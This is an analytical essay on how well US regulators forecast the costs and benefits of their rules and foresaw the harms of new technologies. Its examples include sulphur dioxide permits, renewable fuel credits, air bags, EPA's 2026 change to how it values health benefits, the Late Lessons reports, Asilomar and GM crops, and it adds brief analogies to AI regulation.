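When an agency takes comments on a proposed rule, firms are quick to complain if the cost estimate is too low, but nobody has much reason to complain if it is too high. OSHA predicted that its 1987 formaldehyde rule would cost metal foundries $11.4 million a year, but the actual cost was about $6 million. The agency had overlooked low-formaldehyde materials that were already on sale. Harrington and colleagues think that if OSHA had underestimated the cost instead, it would probably have heard about the mistake before it issued the final rule.

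Comments also change the rule. A study of EPA's industrial wastewater limits from the 1970s found that the affected industries wrote most of the comments. From one draft to the next, EPA loosened the limits and raised its cost estimates, though looser limits should be cheaper to meet. Another study found that all 12 EPA rules it examined changed during development in ways that saved money. Some changes are made days before publication without the agency's economists being involved, so the published estimate can be for a stricter rule than the one that takes effect. Harrington and colleagues believe that this happens often, but their evidence is anecdotal.

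Occasionally a cost estimate is wrong because the agency changes course after the rule is final. EPA expected its 1986 ban on the weedkiller dinoseb to cost peanut farmers about $70 million in the first year. It then gave farmers in several states emergency permission to use paraquat, which was more cost-effective, and they saved about $400,000 a year. EPA's forecast had assumed that farmers wouldn't have paraquat, and the saving came with a different environmental risk.

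### Weak compliance and missing costs

When firms ignore a rule, its cost and its benefit fall together. OSHA's consultant expected three steel companies to spend about $91 million on the coke oven standard, and they spent $5 million to $7 million. For its 1978 lead standard OSHA forecast $150 million of capital spending, but by 1994 firms had spent about $20 million. They had relied on hygiene and protective gear instead of cleaning the air, which still contained more lead than the standard allowed. (A fall in lead prices had also shrunk the industry.)

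A rule can cost more and achieve less than forecast even when people obey it. EPA expected repairs to cars that failed its enhanced emissions test to raise their fuel economy by 12.6 percent. In Arizona the improvement was 3.5 percent, and many repaired cars failed again. Drivers therefore paid more than EPA had forecast, after allowing for fuel savings, and air quality improved less.

Omitted costs make estimates too low. For three of five hazardous waste rules that Fraas and Randall Lutter examined in 1996, EPA left items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps out of its cost estimates because it wasn't sure the rules covered them. The rules did cover them, and EPA later exempted them, saving an estimated $200 million.

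Estimates of the less visible costs, such as disrupted production, vary widely. One study of the steel industry found that a dollar of reported spending on pollution control could raise a firm's total costs by as much as $12. A study of 11 industries by Morgenstern and colleagues put the figure at 80 cents, which would mean that the controls saved firms some money elsewhere. This range is too wide to tell whether omitted costs outweigh the errors that push estimates up.

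### Sulphur dioxide permits and renewable fuel credits

The price of a tradable permit can be a misleading check on a cost forecast, because it measures marginal cost, the cost of removing the last unit of pollution. A power plant will pay for a permit to emit a ton of sulphur dioxide only if removing that ton would cost it more. The average cost per ton can be much lower, since plants make the cheapest cuts first. If the cost of each further ton rises steadily from zero, the average is half the marginal cost, so a perfect forecast of average cost would look 50 percent too low beside the permit price.

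The forecast price of sulphur dioxide permits was about $250 a ton, twice the actual price of about $125, according to a comparison of comparable figures by the economist Dallas Burtraw, cited by Harrington and colleagues. The popular version of the story puts the error at a factor of ten or more because it compares industry's highest forecast, $1,500 a ton, with permit prices of $150 or less.

In 1990 the consultancy ICF predicted that the total cost of the first phase would be $450 million to $860 million a year. Two later studies put the 1995 cost within that range, at $726 million and $832 million. Utilities had spent heavily on scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gas, and had cut emissions early to save permits for the stricter second phase. By the end of the first phase, emissions were about 30 percent below the cap. The money spent on a scrubber does not affect the price at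 which its owner will sell a permit, so permits can be cheap even when the programme has been expensive.

Suppliers needed a credit for each required gallon of renewable fuel, and Morgenstern reports that credit prices rose as much as 1,400 percent above EPA's cost estimate. Lade, Lin and Smith (2015), in *Ex Post Costs and Renewable Identification Number (RIN) Prices*, fault EPA for using average costs to predict the effect on fuel prices, which depend on marginal cost. This mistake helps explain why credit prices exceeded the estimate. They also fault EPA for ignoring the "blend wall", the 10 percent limit on ethanol in most American petrol. Going beyond that limit required special vehicles and pumps, which were scarce.

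The price of a compliance credit can be far higher than the average extra cost of the fuel. Suppose a law requires 14 billion gallons of biofuel. The first 13 billion cost no more than petrol, but the last billion lies beyond the blend wall and costs $1.40 a gallon extra. The average extra cost is 10 cents a gallon, while the credit price is $1.40, or 1,300 percent higher. An agency that predicted a 10-cent credit would be badly wrong. But a critic who multiplied $1.40 by all 14 billion gallons would get $19.6 billion, when the fuel's extra cost is only $1.4 billion. The other $18.2 billion is a transfer to biofuel producers. So although the 1,400 percent figure is good evidence that EPA misjudged the market, it is a poor guide to how much the programme cost society.

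### Why the technology forecasts failed in opposite directions

Forecasters expected scrubbers to remove 80 to 85 percent of the sulphur dioxide and to work about 85 percent of the time. In practice both figures were about 95 percent. For a plant that keeps running while its scrubber is down, this difference raises the share removed over a year from roughly 70 to 90 percent. Engineers also found that many older boilers could burn a mixture with 40 percent low-sulphur coal, whereas forecasters had assumed 5 percent.

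EPA projected that production of cellulosic ethanol, a renewable fuel made from grasses and farm waste, would grow more than 400-fold, from less than 10 million gallons in 2011 to 4.25 billion in 2016. The industry did not exist when Congress passed the renewable fuel law in 2007.

The difference lies in what firms could fall back on. Scrubbers already worked, so their cost limited what a power plant would have to spend. A new method would matter only if it was cheaper, so surprises would almost always lower the cost. The fuel law required set volumes of a product that nobody made commercially. When the technology failed, suppliers had to use more expensive biodiesel and imported sugarcane ethanol until EPA cut the requirement.

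An estimate based on existing technology is a reliable upper limit on costs only if the agency knows how well that technology works. When EPA assessed a ban on the pesticide aldicarb in 1988, it correctly predicted which substitutes potato farmers would use but overestimated how well those substitutes worked. A virus spread, and potato losses may have exceeded $100 million. EPA had forecast a cost of $135 million for the ban on all crops, and potatoes accounted for only about 15 percent of aldicarb use.

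The distinction applies fairly directly to AI. Developers already keep records and run safety tests, so the present cost of those activities is a reasonable upper limit on the cost of a rule that requires more of the same. There would be no such limit on the cost of a law that required proof of safety that no existing method can supply.

Lade and colleagues recommend "stress tests" for rules that depend on new technology. EPA's renewable fuel analysis used large, detailed models, but it compared only two baselines with three nearly identical versions of the policy and estimated costs only for the long run. Neither baseline combined cheap oil with expensive crops. A simpler model would have let EPA test many more cases, including bad ones. Morgenstern adds that rules that depend on new technology need a "plan B", such as a provision that automatically relaxes the requirement if costs exceed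 a set level.

### Does regulation cause the innovation that makes it cheap?

Goodstein and Hodges argue that firms invent cheaper methods because regulation forces them to. In 1991 the economist Michael Porter went further and suggested that such innovation could offset some or all of the cost of compliance. These claims need careful testing because, if they are right, regulators could safely ignore many high cost forecasts.

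The CFC phase-out supports the view that regulation can induce innovation that cost forecasts miss. In 1986, when forecasters made the first cost estimate, no one had a commercial process for making HFC-134a. After 1991, most new American cars used it in their air conditioners instead of CFC-12. Carmakers would have had little reason to switch without the restrictions. Fraas and colleagues also conclude, partly from a study of scrubber patents, that the sulphur dioxide programme induced more innovation than expected.

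Other cases look similar but have different causes. Textile mills met the cotton dust standard for about $83 million a year instead of the forecast $280 million, largely because foreign competition had pushed them to modernise. Western coal was cheap in good part because of railway deregulation. Carmakers were developing cleaner paint before the 2004 rule because of both foreign competition and the expectation of regulation, so the rule was only partly responsible.

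Some rules also required innovation that didn't happen. The smelting technologies that OSHA had counted on for its lead standard made no progress, and the only American smelter using one of them went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. Cellulosic ethanol failed even though the law guaranteed it a market. Regulation can clearly prompt innovation, but regulators can't rely on that innovation arriving on time.

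Motorway and weapons projects usually run over budget. Harrington and colleagues ask why technical progress doesn't prevent this if it so reliably lowers the cost of regulation. Part of the answer may be that a regulated firm keeps whatever it saves by finding a cheaper method, while a contractor paid its costs plus a fee does not.

Compliance costs depend on time as well as pressure. If an industry protests that a rule will ruin it, wins a delay of several years and then complies cheaply, its forecast may have been about right for the original deadline, even though critics will say it exaggerated. Work on CFC substitutes was intense during the two years EPA spent developing its rule, and the 1988 cost forecast was much lower than the one from 1986.

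The CFC case also suggests that costs can rise when firms get less time than expected. EPA's 1988 analysis considered cuts of 40 percent by 1994 and 70 percent by 1998. Treaty amendments then sped up the phase-out, and the United States reached those levels in 1990 and 1993, before some of the cheaper substitutes were ready. Costs rose above EPA's lower scenario, probably partly because of the faster schedule. However, extra time does not guarantee lower costs. States introduced the enhanced vehicle tests years late, and the cost per car was still higher than EPA had forecast.

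## Whether safety and environmental rules prevented as much harm as predicted

American agencies have overestimated the benefits of their rules far more often than they have underestimated them. The tendency is strongest for workplace safety rules and weaker for car safety rules. Agencies often overestimate costs too, but the two errors don't reliably offset each other.

### What goes into a benefit forecast

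To predict how much harm a rule will prevent, an agency in effect multiplies four estimates:

Harm prevented = baseline harm × effectiveness × compliance × behaviour

Effectiveness is the share of the harm that a safeguard removes when people use it. Compliance is the share of firms or people who use it. The last factor accounts for changes in behaviour, such as drivers taking more risks in safer cars.

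Suppose 1,000 people a year die in a certain kind of crash. A device prevents 40 percent of those deaths in cars that have it, 90 percent of cars have it, and riskier driving cancels a tenth of the gain. The forecast is 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 324 lives saved. If each of the four numbers in that calculation turns out to be 20 percent lower than the agency assumed, the device saves only 133 lives, and the forecast was 2.4 times the actual figure. Some of these errors can only make the forecast too high. For example, an agency that assumes full compliance can overestimate compliance but can't underestimate it.

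The last step is to put a money value on the result. For deaths, agencies use the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. In an example from Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, people pay an average of $10 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, so the value is $10 × 100,000, or $1 million.

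A single estimated effect can account for most of a rule's predicted benefits. *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock 2008) describes EPA's analysis of removing lead from petrol, which predicted net benefits of $4 billion to $20 billion over four years. Lower blood pressure in adults accounted for more than $18 billion of the benefits. The other benefits, including children's health and savings on car maintenance, came to less than $6 billion, against costs of under $2 billion. Without the blood pressure effect, the predicted net benefits are therefore roughly at the low end of the range.

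### How often agencies expected too much

The Office of Management and Budget's *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), the source of OMB's cost tallies, also assessed benefit forecasts for 39 of its 47 rules. The forecasts were too high for 19 rules, accurate for 18 and too low for two. The table breaks down these results by agency.

| Agency | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
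| OSHA (workplaces) | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| NHTSA (road vehicles) | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| EPA, pesticides | 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| EPA, other rules | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Department of Energy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 19 | 18 | 2 | 8 |

The 12 accurate pesticide forecasts are almost no evidence that regulators predict benefits well. OMB measured the benefit of a ban by how much pesticide use it ended, so the forecast was bound to be right unless EPA later relaxed the ban, as it did for aldicarb. Of the 26 forecasts for other rules, 18 were too high, six were accurate and two were too low.

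Skewed outcomes could explain some of this imbalance, as they could for costs. But if an unbiased forecaster made three overestimates for every two underestimates, as in Simpson's simple case, the chance of 18 or more overestimates among 20 errors would be less than one in 200. That calculation assumes the rules are independent, but they aren't fully independent, since six of OSHA's 11 overestimates come from one study. That study, Seong and Mendeloff (2004), found no benefit from three of the rules, on logging, scaffolds and electric power generation. Without OSHA, seven forecasts were too high, five were accurate and two were too low, which is weak evidence of a general bias.

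OSHA's errors had several causes. For formaldehyde in metal foundries, it overestimated the cancer risk, and its benefit forecast was at least ten times too high. It later lifted the cotton dust standard outside the textile industry after deciding that the dust posed no significant risk there. Engineering controls for coke ovens and lead smelters were infeasible, which also kept benefits below the forecast.

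Morgenstern reports a smaller imbalance in the newer case studies from Resources for the Future, where ten benefit forecasts were too high, six were accurate and six were too low. Four of the accurate forecasts were for states in the sewage loan programme, which leaves only two accurate forecasts for federal rules. Five of the six underestimates were for the appliance standards, and eight of the ten overestimates were for pollution from industrial plants, so this tally also depends on a few studies.

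Most of those studies used comparison groups, which can greatly reduce a rule's estimated effect. Suppose emissions at regulated plants fall from 100 units to 60, while emissions at similar unregulated plants fall from 100 to 70. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the full 40-unit drop to the rule, but the comparison group suggests that the rule removed only ten units. When researchers applied this method to EPA's pulp and paper rule, they found that chloroform had fallen almost exactly as predicted. Other organic pollutants had fallen by about half the predicted amount, and particulates had not fallen significantly. In some cases, agencies had relied on old data and missed cuts that firms had already made.

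The economist Randall Lutter used the same approach for a Food and Drug Administration rule against a type of salmonella found mainly in eggs. Lutter compared illnesses from that type with illnesses from other types, which the rule should not have affected. The data were consistent with the rule having had no effect. This counts against the agency's forecast, although a small effect can be hard to detect.

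For most environmental rules, a benefit forecast counts as "accurate" if pollution fell by the expected number of tons. This may be a poor guide to the harm prevented, because total tons don't reflect where the pollution was emitted. OMB rated the benefit forecast for the first phase of the sulphur dioxide programme as accurate. Chan and colleagues studied the second phase and found that trading had moved emissions towards the more densely populated eastern states. They estimated that health damage in 2002 was several billion dollars higher than if each plant had kept to its own allocation of permits.

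Forecasts about rare disasters are even harder to check. OMB rated the forecast for a rule on power failures at nuclear plants as accurate, with the benefit about 1.2 times the prediction. But nobody can count the meltdowns that a rule prevented, so the later estimate of the benefit must also come from a model of the risk. A law meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would have the same problem. A year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the law had worked, because such a year was likely even without the law.

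### Air bags, brake lights and reflective tape

Car safety rules are easier to check because crashes are frequent and authorities record them in detail. Even so, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) greatly overestimated how much harm some rules would prevent and greatly underestimated it for others.

| Rule | Benefit forecast | Cost forecast | Forecast ratio of benefits to costs |
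|---|---|---|---|
| Driver air bags, 1984 | 2.5 times too high | Accurate | 2.4 times too high |
| Adding passenger air bags, 1984 | 4.1 times too high | Too low by a factor of 1.4 | 5.5 times too high |
| High-mounted brake light, 1983 | 8 times too high | Too low by a factor of 2 | 16 times too high |
| Side-impact protection for light trucks, 1991 | Too low by a factor of 2 | Accurate | Too low by a factor of 1.7 |
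| Reflective tape on heavy trucks, 1992 | Too low by a factor of 2 to 3 | Accurate | Too low by a factor of 2 to 3 |

OMB attributes the air bag error to the original analysis, which overstated air bags' effectiveness by a factor of three or more. Seat belts may explain part of the gap. An air bag adds less protection for someone already wearing a belt, and belt use in the United States rose sharply after 1984.

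The third brake light became less cost-effective over time before its performance levelled off. One plausible reason is that drivers notice the light less as more cars have one. If so, an early trial could measure the light's effect correctly and still be a poor guide to its effect once compulsory.

OMB doesn't explain the error in the benefit forecast for reflective tape, which makes trailers easier to see at night. The cost forecast was accurate, so NHTSA probably had the number of trucks about right. It more likely underestimated how many crashes happen because drivers can't see a trailer, or how many of those crashes the tape would prevent.

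None of the overestimates in the table shows that the rule was a mistake. OMB still considered air bags a relatively good investment and the brake light very cost-effective. If a rule's forecast benefits are 50 times its costs, the rule is still worth having even if that ratio is 16 times too high. If the forecast benefits were only slightly above the costs, a much smaller error would be enough to make the costs exceed the benefits.

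### The ergonomics rule that never took effect

OSHA's ergonomics rule was repealed, but by 2003 injuries had still fallen 63 percent more than the agency had expected them to fall after ten years under the rule. OMB called this strong evidence that the rule would have been "counter productive".

OMB did not show that the rule would have done harm, because it compared the actual number of injuries in 2003 with an old forecast. It needed to compare injuries in 2003 with and without the rule. The forecast's baseline was clearly too high, but that error doesn't show whether the rule would have increased or reduced injuries.

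OSHA had predicted a reduction of about 20 percent, or 130,000 injuries a year. If the rule had cut the actual 2003 count of 435,180 by the same percentage, it would have prevented about 87,000 injuries. In that case OSHA's forecast was about 50 percent too high, but the rule would still have been useful. The true benefit could also have been close to zero if employers were already taking most of the required measures. The rule would have been counterproductive only if it had increased injuries, perhaps by leading employers to replace good measures of their own with less effective ones. OMB offered no evidence of that and had no comparison group.

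OSHA changed its injury recording rules in 2002, between the forecast and the 2003 count, which weakens the inference further. If the new recording rules left out about 16 percent of the injuries that the old ones would have captured, that alone would explain why the count was below the forecast that assumed the ergonomics rule would be in force. OMB's discussion of the ergonomics rule doesn't mention the recording change.

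OMB recorded $4.8 billion in annual costs when OSHA issued the rule and an equal saving when Congress repealed it, but it left out the benefits because it considered the estimates too speculative.

### Do the errors in costs and benefits cancel?

If an agency overestimates costs and benefits by the same factor, the ratio between them will still be right. OMB found that the forecast ratio was too high for 22 rules, accurate for 11 and too low for 14. But 15 of these 47 rules lacked a later figure for either costs or benefits, and OMB assumed that the missing figure matched the forecast. For the 32 rules with both figures, the ratio was too high for 15, accurate for eight and too low for nine.

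OMB found that agencies had overestimated the benefits of 13 of those 32 rules. For five of the 13, agencies had also overestimated costs, and in three of those cases the errors offset each other enough to make the forecast benefit-cost ratio accurate. For another six, agencies had underestimated costs, which inflated the ratio further. The cost forecasts for the remaining two were accurate.

This result depends on OMB's judgments about the cost of the coke oven and lead rules. Under Harrington and colleagues' opposite judgments, the errors offset each other for seven rules and compounded each other for four. Neither count supports assuming that the errors generally cancel.

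Whether errors in the cost and benefit forecasts cancel out depends on their cause. Overestimating how much pollution a rule will remove tends to inflate both forecasts, as it probably did for many of the rules that Harrington and colleagues studied. An error about effectiveness may affect only the benefit forecast, because an air bag costs the same whether or not it saves anyone. Testing AI models would likewise cost about the same whether or not the tests caught anything dangerous, so an accurate cost forecast would be no reason to trust the benefit forecast.

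An agency can predict the ratio of benefits to costs accurately and still get the net benefit wrong. NHTSA's 1982 bumper standard made cars cheaper to build but more prone to damage. The agency overestimated both effects by a factor of about two, so its predicted ratio was accurate, but the net benefit was $8 a car instead of the predicted $15.

OMB found that agencies overestimate the ratio of benefits to costs, whereas Harrington and colleagues had earlier found that agencies overestimated cost per unit of benefit about as often as they underestimated it. The results differ partly because the two studies covered different rules. Harrington and colleagues included nine rules whose forecasts did not come from federal agencies, all of which OMB left out. For seven of those nine, the benefits were better relative to costs than predicted.

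The economist Winston Harrington was not persuaded by OMB's comparison. In *Review comments* (2005), on a draft of the report, he noted that about half of the listed studies came from NHTSA. The two or three he looked at measured deaths and injuries but contained no cost estimates. OMB's final report still draws conclusions about costs for all eight NHTSA rules, and these deserve less confidence than its conclusions about benefits. A later review, *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006), again found the comparison problematic, though slightly less so than a widely quoted estimate that regulation costs the American economy $1 trillion a year.

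### EPA stops putting a money value on health

On 12 January 2026, EPA stopped estimating the dollar value of the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The change came when EPA published its analysis of a rule on gas turbines and similar engines. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that the rule weakened pollution limits for turbines at power plants.

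In October 2025, OIRA encouraged repeals without impact assessments. The turbine rule still came with an analysis, but it gave costs in dollars and no dollar figure for health. Resources for the Future reports that deaths avoided by reducing fine particles and ozone have made up most of the estimated benefits of all federal regulation for several decades. EPA set a partial precedent in President Trump's first term, when it left the benefits of reducing particulates out of its analysis of a mercury rule. The Biden administration returned to the earlier practice of including them.

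EPA argues that its old estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". It told reporters that leaving out a dollar value for health effects does not mean ignoring them, and that it would resume the estimates once its models met "rigorous" standards, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). Resources for the Future replies that EPA had published ranges and probability distributions for years, and that the turbine analysis has only six lines on uncertainty about costs. The retrospective studies don't settle the dispute. They show that agencies often overestimate what their rules will achieve, but the studies of air pollution rules mostly measured tons of pollution rather than deaths.

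Losing EPA's health forecasts hinders later checking more than losing the dollar values based on them, because retrospective studies can rarely test the value of a statistical life and most compare physical quantities anyway. EPA has promised to keep quantifying emissions but not health effects. It predicted that its 2024 standard on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and 290,000 lost workdays in 2032, and researchers can compare those numbers with later estimates. If an assessment forecasts only emissions, researchers can calculate the implied deaths themselves, but they would be testing their own forecast instead of EPA's.

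Even a published forecast of deaths from fine particles is hard to test, because no death certificate lists them as the cause. Researchers instead estimate the deaths from pollution levels and a formula linking exposure to mortality. If the original forecast used the same formula, the comparison will not reveal any error in it. An independent check needs health data as well as pollution data. Harrington recommended that major rules require agencies to set up the necessary data collection from the start, and suggested setting aside money for later evaluations.

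## How well regulators foresaw the harms of new technologies

Regulators facing a new technology often have no record of harm to start from, whereas American regulators assessing air bags could start from a count of existing deaths in car crashes. Regulators of new technologies have sometimes missed serious dangers and sometimes acted against dangers that did not exist. Nobody knows how often they make either mistake, because researchers have mostly collected failures and very few of the original forecasts contained a probability.

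### Four outcomes

A simple forecast about whether a technology is dangerous can turn out in four ways.

| | Technology is harmful | Technology is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator expects harm | Harm foreseen | False alarm |
| Regulator expects no harm | Harm missed | Safety foreseen |

When a regulator allows a dangerous technology, the harm it causes eventually exposes the mistake. An unnecessary restriction is harder to detect, because if nobody gets hurt, the restriction may have prevented the harm or there may have been no harm to prevent.

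Suppose a regulator thinks a technology is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, and that a dangerous one would have a 10 percent chance of causing a serious accident each year. After ten years of unrestricted use without an accident, the regulator should lower the probability that the technology is dangerous from 50 percent to about 26 percent. But if safeguards would cut a dangerous technology's yearly risk to 1 percent, ten years without an accident under those safeguards should lower the probability only to about 47 percent, so the regulator would learn almost nothing about whether the safeguards were needed.

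Researchers rarely study correct forecasts of safety, some of which rest on poor evidence. In 1945 the US Public Health Service began a ten-year trial of fluoride in drinking water. By 1951, with the trial far from finished, the Service was promoting fluoridation nationally with the support of the main dental and medical associations. The sociologist Allan Mazur calls this reckless in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (1996), because the safety data were little more than crude comparisons between towns. He accepts that the case for fluoridation's safety was more satisfying by the 1990s.

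### The Late Lessons reports

The best-known collection of missed harms is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Its 14 cases include asbestos, benzene, medical radiation and mad cow disease. The agency asked an expert on each hazard to date the early warnings, trace how people used or ignored them, and describe the resulting costs. A second volume, published in 2013, added cases such as leaded petrol, mercury and tobacco smoke. Its editors concluded that in the historical health cases there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier.

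These reports are good evidence that governments can ignore a sound warning for decades. They can't show how often this happens, because the editors mostly chose cases in which the harm had already been established. The editors took advice on topics from the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational and environmental health, among others, and recruited authors who had already worked extensively on the hazard in question. The resulting histories are well informed, but they leave out warnings that proved wrong, so readers are likely to think the correct ones should have been easy to recognise.

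The editors knew about this gap. For the first volume, they asked industry representatives for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. The second volume therefore included a review of alleged false alarms.

### How many alarms were false?

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that someone had called a false alarm. They found 88 and judged only four to be real false alarms (*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*). Hansen and Tickner updated the review for the 2013 volume and again counted four (*The precautionary principle and false alarms*).

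A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. Hansen and Tickner took the phrase from a scale used by the UN's climate panel, on which it means 67 to 95 percent confidence. The table gives the number of cases in each of their categories.

| Category | Cases | Example |
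|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Only two of the four false alarms involved restrictions on a product. American regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, and for years they were slow to approve food irradiation. The other two were responses to natural diseases. The government vaccinated people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and it had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 in case a blight destroyed much of the crop again.

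The review reasonably excluded alarms that led to no regulation, since it was about regulators' mistakes. In the vaccine case, health agencies correctly forecast that the MMR vaccine would prove safe. They kept recommending it throughout the scare, and large studies later found no link with autism.

The reviewers' standards of proof are more questionable. To call an alarm false, they needed high confidence that there was no harm. That is hard to establish; the international agency that classifies carcinogens, for example, had placed only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. The reviewers called a risk real if there was merely a hazard and some exposure to it. They counted acid rain as real because it had damaged certain sensitive forests, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States, although most forests showed no known damage. Critics who had called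 the danger exaggerated could accept that finding and still think so.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the reviewers labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper-bound assumptions as true values and contested statistical associations as proof of cause. Cox thinks this may explain why the reviewers found so few false alarms. A Scientific Alliance commentary, published by Cambridge Network, objects in particular to the "jury is still out" category, though it wrongly lists the MMR vaccine there.

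The 32 unresolved cases matter more than the four false alarms because, depending on how they turn out, the final count could be anywhere from 60 real risks and four false alarms to 28 real risks and 36 false alarms.

The choice of cases is also a problem. ACSH's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, apparently one of the main sources of the 88 cases, included scares over risks that were real but very small, or that campaigners had not weighed against a product's benefits. Hansen and Tickner's definition automatically excludes such cases. More fundamentally, a list of accusations can only show how many of them were sound, not what share of regulations were mistaken.

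Edward Lawless's list of public controversies over technology is a better sample because he drew it up in the 1970s, before anyone knew which warnings were right. Mazur later judged how 31 of the controversies, from 1948 to 1971, had turned out. According to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, a false alarm rate of 42 percent. The rate in the review of 88 cases was under 5 percent, but the two figures measure different things, since Mazur counted public warnings whether or not a government acted on them. Still, Mazur's result suggests that false alarms are not rare among warnings that regulators have not yet screened.

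Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from a government agency or a campaign group. Warnings that got more news coverage were no more or less likely to be right.

### When a false alarm is a good bet

Acting on a false alarm can still be a good decision. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. One of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss that large, the program was worth its budget as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5 percent.

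The programme ended up costing more than that. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over reports linking it to a rare nerve disease. Including lawsuits and state spending, the programme cost roughly $225 million. That raises the break-even probability to about 6 percent, without counting the deaths and injuries, and a less effective vaccine would raise it further. OMB had asked how likely the epidemic was, but Hansen and Tickner record no numerical answer. Without one, nobody can tell whether the experts misjudged the odds or made a sensible decision that turned out badly.

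One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others thought distribution would then take too long. In 1957, only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the main outbreaks.

### Missed harm: medical radiation

In 1934 the international body responsible for radiation protection based its first permissible dose on a mistaken forecast. Doctors knew by the 1920s that large doses of X-rays caused burns and cancer. But they believed that radiation had to do visible damage before it could cause cancer, so they expected a dose too small to burn the skin to be safe.

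Mazur recounts that Harrison Martland had already published evidence against that belief. From 1925, Martland studied women in New Jersey who had painted watch dials with radium and shaped their brushes with their tongues. By 1931, 18 of roughly 800 had died, and others had bone cancer or decaying jaws, often years after leaving the job. Martland calculated that ten millionths of a gram of radium in the skeleton could kill. But his warning was about quack tonics, not other doctors' X-ray machines. Doctors kept using X-rays to shrink children's tonsils, and decades later researchers linked the treatment to thyroid cancer.

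The international body halved the limit in 1950. In 1956, as leukaemia reached abnormally high levels among Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs, it cut the limit again to about a third, which was roughly a sixth of the limit set in 1934.

The original limit failed because it relied on an effect that appeared quickly to predict one that took decades. A capability threshold for AI could fail similarly if legislators chose a test because it was easy to run, and the dangerous uses depended on something the test didn't measure.

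### Hidden outcome: recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. According to Yi (2025), the alarm began in 1971 because Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria. In 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a pause in some experiments. In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to resume them.

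Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, summarised the conference's conclusion that most recombinant DNA work could go ahead under safeguards that matched its estimated risk, graded as minimal, low, moderate or high. Minimal-risk work required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating and smoking. High-risk work required air locks, showers and microbes that could not grow outside the laboratory. The participants wanted scientists to postpone a few kinds of experiment, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

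They gave no probabilities for these grades and admitted that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They expected to revise the grades and wrote that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected.

The US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded in 1976 and relaxed them substantially over the next several years. By 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by modified bacteria. No known outbreak has come from the kinds of experiments that worried the scientists at Asilomar.

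Admirers treat Asilomar as a case of danger foreseen and averted, while sceptics could equally call it a false alarm. The lack of known harm under the strict rules fits both views. The lack of known harm after the rules were relaxed is more informative, because many more laboratories were then doing the work with fewer precautions. It suggests that most of the routine experiments were never very dangerous, but it is weaker evidence about the most hazardous ones, which remained under tighter control.

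Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the meeting's legacy as its model of scientific self-regulation rather than its specific rules. For forecasting, the meeting's most useful feature was the plan to start with strict safeguards and loosen them as evidence came in, which let scientists gradually test their guesses about risk.

### Contested case: genetically modified crops

American and European regulators made different forecasts about genetically modified crops. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration said it knew of no meaningful general difference between foods from these crops and other foods. American farmers began planting the crops widely in 1996. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004.

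This split allowed a comparison that a single worldwide policy would have prevented. In 2016 a committee of the American National Academies compared long-term disease patterns in North America, where people had eaten these foods for about 20 years, with those in western Europe, where they mostly had not. It found no sign that the foods had caused disease. National trends could hide a small effect, but they are strong evidence against the more alarming predictions about health.

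Environmental forecasts are harder to judge. In 1999 the entomologist John Losey and colleagues reported that monarch butterfly caterpillars often died after eating leaves dusted with pollen from maize modified to kill insects. Field studies published two years later found that caterpillars rarely encountered enough pollen to harm them, and that the risk from most commercial varieties was negligible. Other crops, modified to survive weedkiller, let farmers clear their fields of milkweed, the only plant the caterpillars eat. Some ecologists blame this for part of the monarch's later decline, though others dispute how much it mattered. The prediction that modified crops would harm monarchs may therefore have been partly right, but because of the loss of milkweed rather than toxic pollen.

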